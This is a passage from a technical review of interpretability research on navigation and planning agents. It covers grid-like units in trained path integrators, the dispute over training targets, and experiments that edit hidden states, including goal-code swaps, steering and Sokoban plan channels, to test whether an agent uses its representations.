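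The same method can compare agents trained from different seeds. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, tested whether one agent could act on another's code. They split each agent into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses the action, then connected encoders to controllers from separately trained agents. When both parts came from agents trained on a car-racing game with a green background, the combined agents averaged 175 points without alignment and 822 with it, comparable to the original agents' scores.

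Alignment worked much less well in a spacecraft-landing game, although it was still better than no alignment. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small mismatches between the codes were enough to cause crashes. An alignment that is accurate enough for a decoder may therefore not be accurate enough for an agent. The agents in this study had no recurrent memory. In a recurrent agent, an error in a translated hidden state could persist through later updates. When Wijmans and colleagues moved memories between blind agents, they avoided this problem by training the second agent to read the first one's memory.

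Representational similarity analysis doesn't require alignment, because rotating a code doesn't change the distances between its activity patterns. In Si and Qin's image networks, the similarities among responses to different images were much more stable than the responses themselves. But the analysis also can't detect rotation. In the example, the distances are identical before and after a 60-degree rotation, so the analysis would show no change even though the old decoder's $R^2$ has fallen to zero.

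## Training experiments on when grid-like codes appear

Rotating the hidden state leaves position as easy to decode as before, but it can change what each unit responds to. For example, a rotation that mixes grid-like units with different spacings might leave no unit that looks like a grid cell. The claim that navigation agents develop grid cells is therefore more specific than the claim that their memory contains position, because it concerns individual units. Researchers have argued for years about whether networks develop such units because navigation requires them or because the training targets favour them. Most of the evidence comes from supervised networks, which learn from the correct position at every step, not from agents trained by reward.

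### The grid score

To find grid-like units, researchers divide the arena into small squares and average a unit's activity in each, which gives a map. They then slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two match at every offset. For a grid cell, the resulting picture, called an autocorrelogram, has a peak in the centre and six more in a ring around it. Finally, they rotate the autocorrelogram about its centre and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself after 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. One common version of the grid score is

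$$\text{grid score} = \min(r_{60}, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30}, r_{90}, r_{150})$$

where $r_{60}$ is the correlation after a 60-degree rotation, and so on. If the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 0.7 and 0.6, and the highest of the other three is −0.1, the score is 0.7. A square lattice matches itself after 90 degrees, so its score is negative. A similar 90-degree score picks out square lattices.

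A unit's activity map can get a high grid score without being a lattice. Blurring a map of random values produces blobs of similar size, fairly evenly spaced, and in a small arena some of these maps will look roughly hexagonal by chance. A count of grid-like units therefore means little without a baseline, and it also depends on the score threshold.

### Two results from 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 100 recurrent units to path-integrate. The networks received a simulated animal's speed and heading and output its x and y coordinates. Training penalised position errors, high activity, and large input and output weights, and the units were noisy. Some units developed grid-like maps. Others were active in stripes or along walls, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps.

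The lattices were rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats' grid cells form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei note that laboratory rats have presumably been in enclosures of other shapes, and suggest recording from rats raised in a single square enclosure.

The best-known result came from DeepMind in the same year. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues gave an LSTM the velocity of a simulated rat in a 2.2-metre square arena. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 linear units, which fed the outputs. They trained the network to output the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells (cells that fire when an animal faces a certain way) for the rat's true position and heading. During training, dropout silenced a random half of the linear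 units at each step. After a 15-second path, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

Of the 512 linear units, 129 (25.2%) had significantly higher grid scores than shuffled versions of their firing fields. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, and the ratio of about 1.5 between neighbouring clusters is within the range reported for rodents. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times and found that an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No units were grid-like when they trained it without regularisation such as dropout. They called regularisation critical, but still described the result as grids emerging "in a generic network trained to path integrate".

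They then built the network into an agent whose actions were controlled by a second LSTM, trained by reinforcement learning. The grid network continued to learn from place and head-direction targets, now with noisy velocity signals and occasional position cues from vision. In this network, 21.4% of the linear units were grid-like. Reward therefore did not produce the grid-like units. The linear layer carried nothing from one step to the next, so these units were not part of a hidden state either.

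In mazes with several rooms, the agent with the grid network reached its goal more often than a human expert or agents without the network. This is good evidence that such a network helps an agent navigate, but it doesn't show that an agent trained only on reward would develop one.

### Smoothed noise and the choice of target

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues tried to connect two explanations of grid cells that had seemed unrelated, one based on circuits with hand-tuned connections and the other on networks that learn a task. Their longer account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), also challenged DeepMind's result. It reports that the units in Banino's network had grid scores no higher than those of low-pass filtered noise, the blurred noise described above.

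The two studies used different baselines, so both results can be correct. Blurred noise is probably the stricter baseline, because its blobs are already fairly evenly spaced. Banino's network also failed a separate test. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed, the network's activity usually froze at its boundary values, whereas biological grid cells continue to fire in a spatial pattern.

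Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagonal grids from a simpler recurrent network by preventing negative activity in its units. A penalty on large recurrent weights helped the network track position beyond the training arena. When analyzed with persistent homology, which counts holes much as persistent cohomology does, the network's stable activity patterns had the barcode of a torus, like the grid modules in Gardner and colleagues' rats. This is stronger evidence than a grid score because it describes the whole population, and blurred noise did not produce a similar structure.

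They also varied the place-cell targets in three types of network. Some targets had an inhibitory surround, meaning that target activity was lower just outside the place field than far from it.

| Place-cell target | Non-negativity required? | Maps that developed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, without a surround | No | Square grids |
| With a surround | No | Irregular, roughly periodic patterns |
| With a surround | Yes | Hexagonal grids |

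One of the three networks had no recurrence and did not path-integrate, yet it followed the same pattern. This suggests that the grids depend on the targets and the non-negativity constraint, whether or not the network path-integrates.

### Why a difference-of-Gaussians target favours one spacing

A target with a surround can be written as a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broader one:

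$$f(x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the centre of the place field, $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$ are the heights of the bumps, and $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ are their widths, with $\sigma_I > \sigma_E$.

According to the theory, a single unit best reconstructs all the place-cell targets through one layer of weights when its map is the first principal component of the targets, the pattern along which they vary most. If the place fields cover the floor evenly, the principal components are plane waves, which look like evenly spaced stripes. The best map is then the wave whose frequency is strongest in the targets.

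A Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency. Let $k$ be the spatial frequency, which is 2π divided by the distance between stripes. Along one dimension, and leaving out a constant factor, the transform of the target is

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E \sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - \alpha_I \sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

and the power at each frequency is the square of this. With $\alpha_I = 0$, only the narrow Gaussian remains, and its transform is highest at $k = 0$. A frequency of zero means uniform activity, with no stripes. Subtracting the broad Gaussian removes mostly low frequencies, because the transform of a broad bump is narrow. High frequencies were weak to begin with, so the power that remains lies in a band between the two.

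If the two bumps have equal totals, they cancel exactly at $k = 0$, and the transform peaks at

$$k_*^2 = \frac{2}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2}\,\ln\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

This holds in one or two dimensions. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, $k_*$ is about 0.080 per centimetre, so the stripes are about 78 cm apart. Doubling both widths doubles this distance, so the choice of target determines the spacing.

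On a two-dimensional floor, waves of this frequency can run in any direction, and every mixture of them reconstructs the targets equally well. The non-negativity constraint favors mixtures that form a triangular lattice. Two waves of height 1 at right angles add up to a square grid that ranges from −2 to 2, while three waves with directions 60 degrees apart can add up to a triangular lattice that ranges from −1.5 to 3. The triangular lattice has much shallower dips for its height, so it loses less when activity can't go below zero. In the example, its peaks would be about 91 cm apart.

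Only some waves fit between the walls of a small square arena. If the target favours long waves, the few that fit run mainly parallel to the walls and combine into square grids. Sorscher and colleagues connect this with the square grids that Cueva and Wei found.

### More than 11,000 path integrators

The theory describes how a unit should represent fixed targets, but not how a recurrent network learns to path-integrate. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested what such networks learn by training more than 11,000 of them with different architectures, activation functions, optimisers and targets, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grids before. A network counted as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The grid-cell test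 was lenient, since a map with triangular symmetry can score highly without repeating across the arena.

Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few passed the test for grid cells. Networks that had to report x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or the activity of Gaussian place cells did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes. A softmax scales a set of values so that they sum to one, so subtracting a broad softmax from a narrow one approximates the balanced case in the formula above.

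Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers by Sorscher's group described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the group's code used a difference of softmaxes. When the broad Gaussian is as tall as the narrow one, its total is much larger, so the two don't cancel at zero frequency as the softmaxes do, and uniform activity has the most power. Networks trained on the equal-height target failed to develop grids. In a finer search over the relative heights, only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the softmax version, and two runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did poorly.

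Real place cells can have several fields, and their fields vary in width. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these properties, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but developed no grid cells. When grids did appear, each network nearly always had only one spacing. As the Fourier argument predicts, the width of the target set that spacing, so the model could not have predicted the spacing of grids in the brain.

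The share of networks with grid cells depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it can't be used to estimate how likely grid cells are in general. But thousands of networks integrated paths accurately without grid cells, which shows that path integration doesn't require them.

### Reply and rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, described this reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already explained when grids should appear. Sorscher and colleagues also presented grids that persisted when the target's width changed, and new code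 in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that fine-tuning was not their objection. All deep learning needs some tuning, but in their view researchers had picked targets that contain the lattice and then presented the lattice as a consequence of path integration. They also disputed the new results:

- The reply had varied the target's width only from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, small changes could make the grids disappear, even in networks as large as the reply's.
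- The code for Gaussian targets used a more complex network similar to Banino's, with 50% dropout, and its lattices were square. Reducing the dropout removed them without harming path integration.
- Non-negative networks developed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although the theory says that non-negativity should favour hexagons.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues describe centre-surround outputs as essential and accept that grid cells alone don't imply path integration, since a network that doesn't path-integrate can develop them too. However, the paper's highlights mention path integration and non-negative firing but not the surround. A reader of the highlights could easily conclude that the first two are enough, which the results from the 11,000 networks contradict.

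Researchers still disagree about whether the target is biologically reasonable. Dorrell and Whittington side with the critics on this, noting that plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and that nobody has found evidence for the proposed link between place and grid cells. But they don't consider the need for tuning a decisive objection, since the brain could use the right parameters.

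Hexagonal grids can also develop from Gaussian targets if researchers add a different ingredient. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, adjusted the velocity input so that a short step of a given length always moves the network's activity by the same distance, whatever the direction:

$$\lVert v(x + \Delta x) - v(x) \rVert \approx s\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert$$

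Here $v(x)$ is the activity at position $x$, and $s$ is a scaling factor. With this requirement, hexagonal patterns appeared in several types of recurrent network. The requirement is easier to justify than an inhibitory surround because it makes distances in the memory reflect distances on the floor. But the researchers still imposed it, and it did not emerge from path integration.

### Predicting recordings from a trained network

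One possible way to settle the dispute is to test which networks best match real neurons. Nayebi and colleagues had done this in 2021, using linear regression to predict the maps of mouse entorhinal neurons from the maps of a trained network's units. The best networks predicted the neurons' maps nearly as well as neurons from other mice did.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that this success had little to do with grid cells. They measured the effective dimensionality of each network's maps and found that networks with higher dimensionality had better published prediction scores. A regression can fit more patterns when the maps span more dimensions, whether or not the network resembles a brain. They caution that this correlation is preliminary evidence.

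A control experiment by Sorscher and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They generated random maps that matched the entorhinal recordings only in their averages and correlations. These maps predicted the activity of a rat's neurons about as well as recordings from another rat did. Perfect hexagonal grids did considerably worse. Good predictions of entorhinal activity are therefore weak evidence that a network has grid cells.

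### What path integration contributes

In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration still matters for grid cells because it explains why all the lattices in a real grid module share an orientation. Models that only represent position can produce hexagonal maps, but their lattices fall into two groups, rotated by about 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration to the same models aligns the lattices.

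The review also explains why most models develop only one module. Some training objectives continue to reward a network for pushing apart locations that it already distinguishes well. Others stop rewarding separation once two locations are distinct enough, so training concentrates on the pairs whose representations are still too similar. The table shows the best code under each kind of objective when units are scarce.

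| What the code must do | Objective keeps rewarding separation | Objective stops once locations are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position | Place cells with one field | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Also support path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

When there are more units than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases, so an agent with a large memory and a small arena may not need grids. These results depend on the assumption that activity can't be negative, so they don't apply directly to a GRU, whose hidden state ranges from −1 to 1.

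Dorrell and Whittington consider it well established that recurrent networks robustly learn grid cells if they must path-integrate, represent position and obey biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity. They also say it is unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. This second claim fits the evidence better, since many of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks seem to have met the general conditions without developing grid cells.

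According to the review, only two models derive several aligned modules as the best solution, one by its own authors and their collaborators and one by Schaeffer's group. Both combine path integration with an objective that keeps locations distinct, and neither needs place-cell targets. The former critics of the path-integration account therefore now include path integration in their explanation, but do not consider it sufficient.

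Even units that closely resemble grid cells may not do what grid cells do in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe standard recurrent networks that can track position without their grid units. Units active in stripes appear to do the path integration instead, and the networks split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems. In rodents, the evidence favours a different mechanism, in which cells tuned to both a lattice and a direction of movement shift activity from one grid cell to the next.

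### Grid and place fields from sensory prediction

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed the place-cell targets. They trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked version of the current one, along with the animal's speed and change of heading. The network received no coordinates or reward, but the observations did carry spatial structure because nearby locations produced similar ones.

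Half of the units received these inputs, and the other half received signals only from other units. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit the units it connected to, as is typical of real neurons. After training, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like. The grid-like units were mostly in the half without direct input. Place-like units appeared earlier in training than grid-like ones, as place cells appear before grid cells in young rodents.

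The evidence for place-like units is stronger than the evidence for grid-like units. Across ten random seeds, the network had 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units and 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units, the latter about 1.5% of the network. Those counts used a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and lowering it to 0.1 raised the count of grid-like units in the main network from 58 to 542. Wang and colleagues argue that the lower threshold captures lattices that become distorted near the walls, and they used it to show that both types of unit appear across a wide range of settings. However, irregular maps also pass the lower threshold more easily, so the higher counts are hard to interpret without a comparison with blurred noise.

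The grids again depended on details of the network. Letting units both excite and inhibit reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3, and letting each unit learn a constant offset to its input left none. Grid-like units still formed without the movement signal, probably because changes in the observations already reveal how the animal is moving. Like most earlier models, the network developed only one module. These results show that grid-like units can form without place-cell targets, but not that prediction reliably produces them.

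### Spatial fields under reward

None of these experiments shows what reward alone would produce, but *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) comes closer. Its agent has a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and learns to find an invisible reward in a maze from a first-person view. A pretrained, frozen image network gives the agent 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time.

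The memory is a set of chains with fixed, hand-built connections. When a feature becomes active, it starts a wave of activity that moves along its own chain one unit per step, so each unit is active a fixed time after the feature appeared. Training with reward changed only the layers that read from the memory and the connections into it.

Over training, units in the memory and in the layer that reads it developed localised place fields rather than grid-like ones, although nobody had trained the agent to report its position. To test whether behaviour depended on these fields, Lin and colleagues scrambled the outgoing weights of the 32 units in the readout layer that carried the most information about location. The agent's success rate fell by 4.9%, and its average path grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Scrambling the 32 least informative units did not impair performance.

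The design of the memory helps explain the fields. If a feature is active at one landmark and the agent always takes the same route from there, a unit that responds 20 steps later will respond at about the same place each time. Units further along the chains had broader fields, which is expected if the agent's routes vary a little. When the researchers moved the reward and trained the agent further, many fields shifted. This looks like the remapping seen in animals, but the new routes or the retrained inputs could have caused it without any unit representing the new goal.

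Place-like units also weren't necessary for good performance. An agent with an LSTM and the usual dense visual input reached the goal in 93% of episodes, although the LSTM's units had no localised fields. The agent with the chain memory and sparse input reached it in 86%. Reward can therefore produce place-like fields in an agent whose memory favours them, but a more conventional recurrent agent solves the same maze with a different code.

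### What grid-like units say about goals

Most of the networks with grid-like units had no goals. They learned to report their position or predict their observations as a simulated animal wandered around, and their training didn't favor any destination. A grid-like unit is therefore evidence about how a network represents its position, but not about where an agent is trying to go.

An agent could use a grid code to work out the direction and distance to a goal by comparing the code for its current location with a stored code for the goal's location, as in Bush and colleagues' account of navigation with grid cells. Banino and colleagues made this possible for their agent. Whenever it reached the goal, they stored the grid layer's activity at that moment and fed it to the policy LSTM as an extra input for the rest of the episode.

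The researchers could decode the distance and direction to the goal from the policy LSTM. In a simple square arena, the correlations between decoded and true values were higher by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction than in an agent with a place-cell module. The agent's goal was therefore represented in the stored code and in the policy LSTM's memory, while the grid layer represented only the current location. Because the researchers supplied the stored code, its presence doesn't show that the agent learned to remember a goal. Replacing it with the code for another location can test whether the agent uses it.

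The absence of grid-like units is just as uninformative about goals. Schaeffer and colleagues' networks tracked position accurately without grids, and Lin and colleagues' LSTM agent found its reward without localised fields. For units with clear spatial maps, a better test is to compute each unit's map separately for each goal. If the map changes with the destination after the researcher matches the agent's routes across goals, the unit carries information about the goal, whatever its grid score.

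## Interventions that test whether a code is used

A unit whose map changes with the destination carries information about the goal, but the agent may not use that information to choose its actions. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state while the agent is running and watch what it does next. How much they can conclude depends on the kind of change they make.

### Four ways to edit a hidden state

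The simplest edit is to silence chosen units by setting them to zero or to their average value. In a recurrent network, the researcher usually has to repeat this at every step, because the next update may restore the information from other units.

Silencing is crude when a variable is spread over many units that also carry other information. Projection removes only the part of the hidden state that a linear decoder reads. If $w$ is the decoder's weights and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, the edited state is

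$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The decoder's output is then the same at every step, because $w \cdot h'$ always equals $w \cdot \bar h$. Suppose two units each have an average of zero, the weights are (2, 1) and the current state is (0.6, 0.2). The decoder's output is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4. Projection changes the state to (0.04, −0.08), and the output becomes zero. A new decoder fitted to the projected states may still recover the variable from other directions, and the researcher then has to remove those too.

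A similar formula sets the reading to any chosen value $\alpha$ with the smallest possible change to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example, setting $\alpha$ to −1.4 reverses the reading and gives the state (−0.52, −0.36).

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \beta w$, regardless of the current reading. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the reading in the example rises from 1.4 to 1.9. With $\beta$ = 1, the units reach 2.6 and 1.2, values that a standard GRU can never produce.

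These edits can move the hidden state along the decoder's weights, but a better direction may be the difference between the average hidden states for two values of the variable, such as a left and a right cue. Some of the decoder's weights serve to cancel noise that the units share, so the weights can differ from the direction in which activity moves when the variable changes.

A swap copies all or part of the hidden state from one episode, the donor, into another, the recipient. If the researcher copies the whole state, the network receives a state that it produced itself. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies swaps to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and checks whether the edited network gives the result that matches the donor's state or merely performs worse. The same check is useful for agents because many kinds of damage can make an agent miss its goal, but few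 would send it straight to the donor's goal.

### A false goal code

Banino and colleagues tested their navigation agent in a 2.5-metre square arena with an unmarked goal. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the simulator moved the agent to a random place, so it could return many times in one episode. The policy LSTM received the stored goal code, the grid layer's activity when the agent last reached the goal.

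In the first test, Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code with the code for a randomly chosen location. The agent went directly to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. Rodents behave similarly in a water maze after an experimenter removes the hidden escape platform. This result meets the definition of causal use because the agent went to the location that the substituted code represented.

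In the second test, they trained an agent without giving its policy LSTM the goal code. This agent performed only as well as a baseline agent with no grid or place-cell input. It still received the grid code for its current location, but that did not make up for the missing goal code. Because this test compares agents with different training, it shows that the goal code helps an agent learn the task, but not how a trained agent uses the code.

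In the third test, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The average score over 100 episodes was 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units, compared with 152.5 for random units and 151.7 for units with patchy maps that were not grid-like. The effect size was 0.38 for both comparisons. If this is the usual difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, an episode with random units silenced would score higher than one with grid-like units silenced about 61% of the time. Silencing the grid-like units also made the distance to the goal harder to decode from the policy LSTM. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.38, compared with 0.45 after silencing random units.

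The grid-like units contributed only slightly more than the others. Intact agents averaged 289 in the square arena, so if the lesion tests used the same arena, most of the loss would have occurred whichever quarter of the code was silenced. Banino and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because their networks trained with an incomplete goal code and could learn to cope with missing units. An animal with a sudden lesion has had no such training. The test may therefore understate how much an ordinary agent would depend on its grid-like units.

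Decoding alone would have given much weaker evidence. The agent tended to head for the goal more accurately in episodes where distance and direction were easier to decode, but the correlations were only about 0.22, or about 5% of the variance.

The false-code test is weaker evidence about goals that an agent forms itself, because the designers supplied this agent's goal code. The agent didn't have to learn that the location was worth remembering or keep it in its own memory.

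### Units that look important and units that matter

Grid-like units can also be unnecessary for the task that seems to explain them. This is true of the networks, mentioned earlier, that track position with units active in bands. Dorrell and Whittington credit the finding to Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues. In a later explanation by Chu and colleagues, the band-like units form two rings, each associated with a different direction, and activity moves around a ring as the agent moves along its direction. The networks then build grid-like units from the bands because the training target favours a particular spatial frequency.

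The grid units in these networks result from path integration, whereas in the standard hand-built models of grid cells they perform it. A researcher who selected units by their grid scores and assumed that they tracked position would have picked the wrong ones. The lesions in Banino's agent don't conflict with this, because they affected a stored goal code, not the process that tracked the agent's position.

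Hawes and Nolan (2024) describe a similar problem in a network trained by reinforcement learning, in their conference poster *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*. Their agent received noisy velocity signals on a straight track and had to stop at a hidden reward location, a task adapted from one they had used with mice. Single units resembled neurons recorded from the entorhinal cortex of mice doing the task. But traditional neuroscience methods did not identify a small group of units that were important for carrying velocity information through the network. Hawes and Nolan found these units with interpretability tools from machine learning.

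The poster also describes a form of goal memory that a decoder could easily miss. When the reward location depended on the context, the network used the same ring of activity to represent track position in every context, but changed the gain, which is how far a given velocity moved the activity around the ring. Suppose the agent stops when an internal count reaches 100. With a gain of 1 per centimetre, it stops after 100 cm, and with a gain of 1.25 it stops after 80 cm. The network needs no separate representation of "80 cm" in its hidden state, because the agent stops at the same count in both contexts. Hawes and Nolan traced the gain to a structure in the input weights and transplanted spatial memories from one context to another. This is good evidence that the mechanism matters, and it means that searching for goals only in the hidden state can miss them.

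### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The most detailed tests of a plan that a network formed by itself use agents that play Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These agents have three recurrent layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, and the layers run three times before each move.

For each square, the decoders in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected paths between boxes and targets. These paths tend to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network often replaces a route that wouldn't work with a longer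 one that would. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They edited the agent's memory by adding the decoder's weights for "never" at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations. The table gives success rates for edits with the decoder's weights and with random weights of similar size.

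| Edited layer | Agent's route, decoder | Agent's route, random | Box's route, decoder | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits, which serve as a control, diverted the agent in about 30% of levels in most conditions, so a success rate of 56% for the box's route in the first layer is weaker evidence than it seems. The results for random weights also varied greatly from one set to another.

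The edits for "never" continued at every step, so they were closer to blocking the short route than to giving the agent a full new plan. But on the long route, the researchers edited only the first square, so the agent had to find the rest of the way itself. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This suggests the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

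### Decodable targets with little effect

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a harder test, on difficult levels not designed for the test. The researchers used the smallest edit that raised the decoder's output to a chosen value, and for directions they also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. The table compares how well they could decode four variables with how often editing each one changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score combines the share of a decoder's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

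| Variable | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often didn't follow an edit if the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. For the best-case figure, the researchers therefore tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked.

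The next target is the closest of these variables to a goal, and editing it had the least effect. This may be because the network doesn't use a separate target variable when it acts, since the path of the box already leads to the target. The edit may also have changed only one of several representations of the target. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a maze agent that tends to reuse the same patterns of activity as it switches targets, instead of using specific channels to track them. A direction fitted to one stage of such an agent's task might have a different effect at another.

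The Sokoban agent could also recover from edits that steered it towards a worse plan. When the researchers stopped editing its memory, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They had edited the memory only at the square under the box, the agent or the target, so the rest still contained information that contradicted the edit.

These experiments show that the plan guides the agent's actions, but not how the network arrives at it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* treats the replacement of unworkable routes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports finding no representation of a plan's value, and concludes with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best.

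### From decoder directions to single channels

Most of the same researchers later found they could read the plan without a decoder. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory (each layer keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square) and classified 59 as path channels. A typical path channel stands for one direction, and high activity at a square means the agent will move, or push a box, in that direction from there.

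To test this classification, they removed what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute its value from the current observation. This kept the activity closer to what occurred in training than setting it to zero throughout would have. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

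Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along a decoder's direction. For the agent's own moves, the success rate was 53.2% with channels and 20.7% with the decoder. For box pushes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. The decoder for the agent's moves therefore detected a plan that the network used, but its direction was poor for changing that plan. With only that decoder, Taufeeque and colleagues might have concluded that the network hardly used the plan.

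Interventions on channels that represent the agent's next action had success rates of about 99%, but this is weak evidence of planning because the policy head reads the next action from those channels. A better test of the mechanism changed the network's weights. Some weights extend a path from one square to the next, and Taufeeque and colleagues predicted that strengthening them would help the agent keep longer paths in memory. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

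### Goals that an agent discovered

Sokoban displays its targets on the board, so the agent doesn't need to remember where they are. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), Wang, Xue and colleagues tested an agent's memory of a goal it had to find. The agent searches a dark 8-by-8 room for a hidden key and then a door. It makes repeated attempts in the same room, so it benefits from remembering what it found.

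The agent is a transformer with a recurrent memory. It keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and a summary of everything earlier in four vectors of 256 numbers. When a new step arrives and the buffer is full, the network rewrites the summary and clears the buffer. The researchers trained the agent only to earn reward, with no auxiliary loss for what the summary should contain. Ridge regression still recovered the key's position well from the summary.

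They then replaced one agent's summary with a summary from a different room. On the next attempt, the agent tended to visit the place where the key had been in that other room. This comes closer than the test of Banino's agent to showing that an agent uses a remembered goal, because this agent found the location, stored it and later acted on it. But the swap replaced the whole summary, including anything it contained about the door. A more specific test would change only the decoded position of the key.

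Swapping an agent's memory can change what it does without changing which goal it chooses. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robot-arm policies that store past observations. In one task, the robot picks up a block and later must return it to its original tray. They created pairs of histories with different original trays but the same current input, and gave the policy each memory in turn.

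The robot's action changed in all 64 pairs, but it favoured the correct tray only 73% of the time. The robot chose correctly with both memories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a second task, the action changed in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray whichever memory it had. If the researchers had measured only whether the action changed, both tasks would have seemed to show that memory guided the robot in every pair.

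The effect of changing the memory may not show in behavior right away. Another experiment replaced the history during ordinary runs with one from a donor episode that had a different target. Both policies then committed to the donor's target in all 48 runs. But after replacements made early in the task, the robot's first movements did not indicate which target it would choose, although it always committed to one later. A researcher who watched only those movements would have wrongly concluded that the memory had no effect.

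### Small memory circuits in DreamerV3

Silencing tests whether an agent needs part of its network. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) tested how little of the network is enough to store and act on memories. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. Sobotka used an optimisation method to find small sets of parameters, called circuits, that could store and act on memories with the rest of the network switched off. Some circuits kept full performance on the task with 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka also used the circuits to modify the agent's behaviour, succeeding 90% of the time on average.

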